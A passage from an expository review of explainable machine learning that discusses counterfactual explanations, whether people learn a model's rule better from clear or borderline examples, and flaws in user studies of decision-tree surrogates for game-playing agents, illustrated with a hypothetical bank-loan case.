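The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes versions of this remedy with formal guarantees. Some ensure that a counterfactual works for every model whose parameters stay within a stated range, and others that it will, with a stated probability, still work after retraining. These guarantees cover only the changes they assume, so they no longer apply if the bank starts to count a third feature.

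The third remedy is to report several points, or a region, where the decision changes. Ana could learn that the bank would accept her with an income of 30,000 and no debt, or with an income of 54,000 and her current debt. She could then choose between these options without anyone fixing the weight c for her. If retraining rules out one option, another may still work.

Freiesleben notes that it is difficult to decide how many points to report and which ones. Ana's two options fit in a sentence, but a model with hundreds of features may have thousands of counterfactuals at nearly the same distance. Whoever chooses which few to show her could leave out the one that changes only her race.

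## Do people learn a model's rule better from borderline examples?

Choosing which few boundary points to show someone is partly a teaching problem. An algorithm that knows a classifier has a single threshold can locate it from two examples, such as 0.619 labeled "refuse" and 0.621 labeled "accept". A person who sees the same examples may not know there is only one threshold, and may not remember the numbers exactly.

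People can also infer the wrong rule from borderline examples. The bank refuses Ben, who earns 39,800 and owes 5,000, and would accept him if he earned 40,000. Someone who sees only this pair could reasonably conclude that the bank accepts everyone who earns at least 40,000. They would then wrongly expect it to accept a customer who earns 45,000 and owes 10,000. An algorithm would have the same trouble with one pair, but it can use hundreds, and few people will look at more than ten.

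### Why clear cases can teach people more

Giguère and Love (2013), in *Limits in decision making arise from limits in memory retrieval*, studied decisions with partly random outcomes, such as predicting who will win a baseball game. Some people trained on the actual mix of cases and others on an idealised version with less randomness. The second group did better when both were tested on the actual mix. Machine classifiers did not benefit from the idealised training.

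The proposed reason is that people decide by recalling a few relevant cases, while a machine can use all of them. Suppose the home team wins 80 percent of games of a certain kind. Always predicting a home win is right 80 percent of the time. But someone who recalls one such game at random and predicts the same result will be right only

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68,

or 68 percent of the time. Recalling three games and going with the majority raises this to 74 percent. More training doesn't help, because a larger store of memories contains the same mix of results. If the home team wins every game in training, any game the person recalls leads to the best prediction, and they are right 80 percent of the time. When Giguère and Love changed the machine classifiers so that they also recalled only a random selection of cases, the classifiers showed the same pattern as people.

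Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, tested the idea by teaching participants to classify breast X-rays as normal or tumorous. One group trained only on images that an earlier study had found relatively unambiguous, and the other on a representative range. The first group was more accurate on a test covering a range of images, but it had difficulty with images very unlike its training images.

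Unlike a baseball game, a deterministic model always gives the same label to the same input, but limited recall could still cause errors near its boundary. Suppose a classifier accepts numbers from 0.62 upwards, and a person judges 0.64 by copying the label of a random training example within 0.05 of it. If the training examples are spread evenly over that range, 30 percent of them are refusals, so the person is wrong 30 percent of the time. Now suppose the person trains only on numbers below 0.52 and above 0.72, and gives each new number the label of the closest training example. The person then judges 0.64 correctly, because the closest example is an acceptance.

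This works only because the gap in the training examples is centred on the threshold. If the clear cases lay below 0.42 and above 0.72, the same person would accept everything above 0.57, and nothing in the training would reveal the mistake. Clear cases can therefore make people more accurate overall without showing them exactly where the boundary is. That may be enough for someone who wants a general sense of how the model behaves, but Ben needs to know how much more he has to earn. Because the gap has to be centred on the threshold, a boundary search can also help a teacher choose clear cases, even if the learner never sees the boundary points.

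### From easy examples to hard ones

Basu and Christensen (2013), in *Teaching Classification Boundaries to Humans*, compared ways to choose and order examples by teaching 54 people two artificial classification tasks. The baseline was to show examples at random. They also tried telling people how difficult each example was, moving from easy examples to harder ones, and using a model of the learner to track which parts of the task each person had mastered. The largest gains came from combining the easy-to-hard order with the model of the learner.

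The model of the learner serves a similar purpose to TREPAN's rule for expanding a tree, which directs queries to where the surrogate is weakest. With people, though, the learner model worked best when the easy examples came first. The experiment compared ways of choosing and ordering examples, so it doesn't show how much people would learn from borderline examples alone.

Psychologists call the benefit of starting with easy discriminations "transfer along the continuum". In a conference abstract, Yule, Perham and colleagues (2021) propose using it to train people to read mammograms. Trainees usually learn this by reviewing thousands of images.

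### Examples that people liked and examples that helped

LEAFAGE, which fits a linear rule around the nearest training example of the other class, also explains a decision by showing people similar training examples. To judge how similar an example t is to the input z, Adhikari and colleagues multiply two distances:

|w·t − w·z| × |t − z|,

where w is the list of weights in the linear rule. The first factor is the difference in the rule's score, and the second is the ordinary distance. Among examples of the other class, this measure favours those just across the boundary, because a small difference in score is enough to reach them.

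The team tested these explanations on 114 members of the public recruited online, keeping the 86 who passed attention checks. Participants imagined that they were looking for a house and had a program that classified houses as low or high in value based on five features, including living area and overall quality. They saw 40 houses with the program's predictions and one of four types of explanation: none, a chart of feature importance, a set of examples, or both. The examples were five similar houses with the same prediction and five with the opposite one. Participants rated each type of explanation, then predicted how the program would classify a house similar to the one they had just seen.

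| Explanation | Felt they understood the prediction (1 to 5) | Score for predicting the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.66 | 8.40 |
| Feature importance | 3.92 | 7.20 |
| Examples | 4.07 | 8.83 |
| Examples and feature importance | 4.13 | 8.56 |

The scores are probably out of 10, since 40 houses divided among four types of explanation gives ten each. Examples raised the average score by 0.43, which was not statistically significant. A feature importance chart lowered it by a statistically significant 1.20, even though people felt they understood the program better with the chart than without it. Some participants said they couldn't tell from the chart what value of a feature would change the prediction.

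The test may have been too easy to show a benefit from examples, as Adhikari and colleagues suspect. The second house was similar to the first, so the program would often give both the same label, and people with no explanation could do well by repeating the first label. The study also can't separate the effect of houses across the boundary from the effect of houses on the same side, because participants who saw examples always saw both kinds.

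Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of models that classified film reviews and predicted incomes. The students made more than 2,100 predictions, some before and some after seeing explanations. One of the five types of explanation, which changed an input step by step until the model's decision flipped, produced no clear improvement. The clear improvements came from LIME on the income data and, when students had to predict the effect of a change to the input, from a method that compares an input with typical examples. But each combination of explanation and dataset had only a few students, so the study could have missed a modest benefit from the boundary examples. As in the LEAFAGE study, people's ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones would help.

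*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) provides some evidence in favour of nearby points. Beginners played a game in which they had to work out which choices of food made imaginary creatures thrive. The game gave them counterfactuals, altered versions of their choices that would have worked better. Players who received the closest counterfactuals learned more than those whose counterfactuals were restricted to plausible inputs, which tend to be farther away. However, the players were learning how to get good results, which may take less knowledge than predicting all of a model's decisions.

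### Reading a tree and predicting an agent

Two of the papers that turn game-playing policies into decision trees include studies with people. Qian and colleagues tested 30 people with training in reinforcement learning for the 2025 extension of SILVER, which fits a tree to boundary states, and 50 for ReShap, which fits a tree to all the states the agent visits. In both studies, participants answered four questions about the tree for the PPO agent in MsPacman. They received a state and the tree, and had to work out which action the tree gives for that state. The researchers recorded their answers and response times. At the end, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

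The correct answer was the tree's action, so participants could score 100 percent by following the branches, even if the agent would have acted differently. For example, someone who read the 2025 tree for the DQN agent in RoadRunner perfectly would get every such question right but mispredict the agent almost half the time. The studies therefore measure how readable a tree is, but not how well people understand the agent.

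They also can't show whether borderline examples help people learn. In the 2025 study, an algorithm learned from the boundary states, and the participants received the finished tree. Neither study had a comparison group that used a tree fitted to random states, or one that predicted the agent's behavior without a tree.

The trust ratings are limited in a similar way, because people can trust a tree for its clear steps without knowing how often it matches the agent. Both papers also describe a second task in which people watch clips of the agent and the surrogate and rate their trust in each, but the only trust rating the papers list among the experiment's measures is the one for the tree.

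Readability is also a low standard when the features have no known meaning. Qian and colleagues used a language model to describe one path through the tree in words. According to this description, the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. The explanation is easy to follow, but we learn nothing from it about how the agent responds to ghosts or pellets.

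### Four questions for a different tree

Another problem with the 2026 study is that its questions don't match the tree in the paper. Qian and colleagues say they based the questions on the printed MsPacman tree for PPO, which first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. In the paper's worked example, the next tests compare feature 7 with 1.97 and feature 11 with 20.08. But the four questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. Most of these values are in the thousands, such as 15,111.683 for feature 12 in the first question, while the feature values in the paper's worked MsPacman examples are all below 13.

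The questions do match the 2025 tree. The path to action 7 that Qian and colleagues trace through it tests the same three features, against thresholds in the thousands. In the second question of the 2026 study, all three values are below these thresholds, so the tree outputs action 7. The inputs in the other three questions follow the opposite branch at the first test.

If participants treated the missing features as zero, all four questions would take the same branch at the first test of the 2026 tree. It seems more likely that the study used the 2025 tree, or that the paper prints the wrong questions. If participants saw the 2025 tree, their answers are about a tree fitted to 36 boundary states and provide no evidence about how readable ReShap's tree is.

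### Mixing clear and borderline examples

These results support showing people clear cases as well as borderline ones, with the clear cases first. The evidence is indirect, because it comes mainly from experiments in which people learned categories rather than a model's decisions. None of the studies compares how well clear, borderline and mixed sets of the same size teach people a model's rule, so we don't know the best proportion of clear to borderline cases.

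For our bank, we might begin with Carla, who earns 60,000, owes 4,000 and gets a loan, and Ana, who earns 18,000, owes 12,000 and doesn't. People could infer from these two cases that income helps and debt hurts. We could then show that Ben, who is refused, would get a loan if he earned 200 more or owed 100 less, which shows how the bank weighs income against debt. We should probably tell people that Ben's case is borderline, so that they don't take him for a typical refused applicant.

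An experiment could test this by giving three groups the same number of examples labelled by the model. One group would see clear cases, another borderline cases and the third a mixture. Participants would then predict the model's decisions on new inputs without a surrogate to consult. Researchers should report scores for ordinary inputs and inputs near the boundary separately, because the best examples for one may not be the best for the other. The test should also include pairs of similar inputs that receive different decisions, so that nobody can do well by repeating the previous answer. LunarLander would suit a test of policies because people can understand features such as speed and angle. Predictions there should be scored against the agent's own action.
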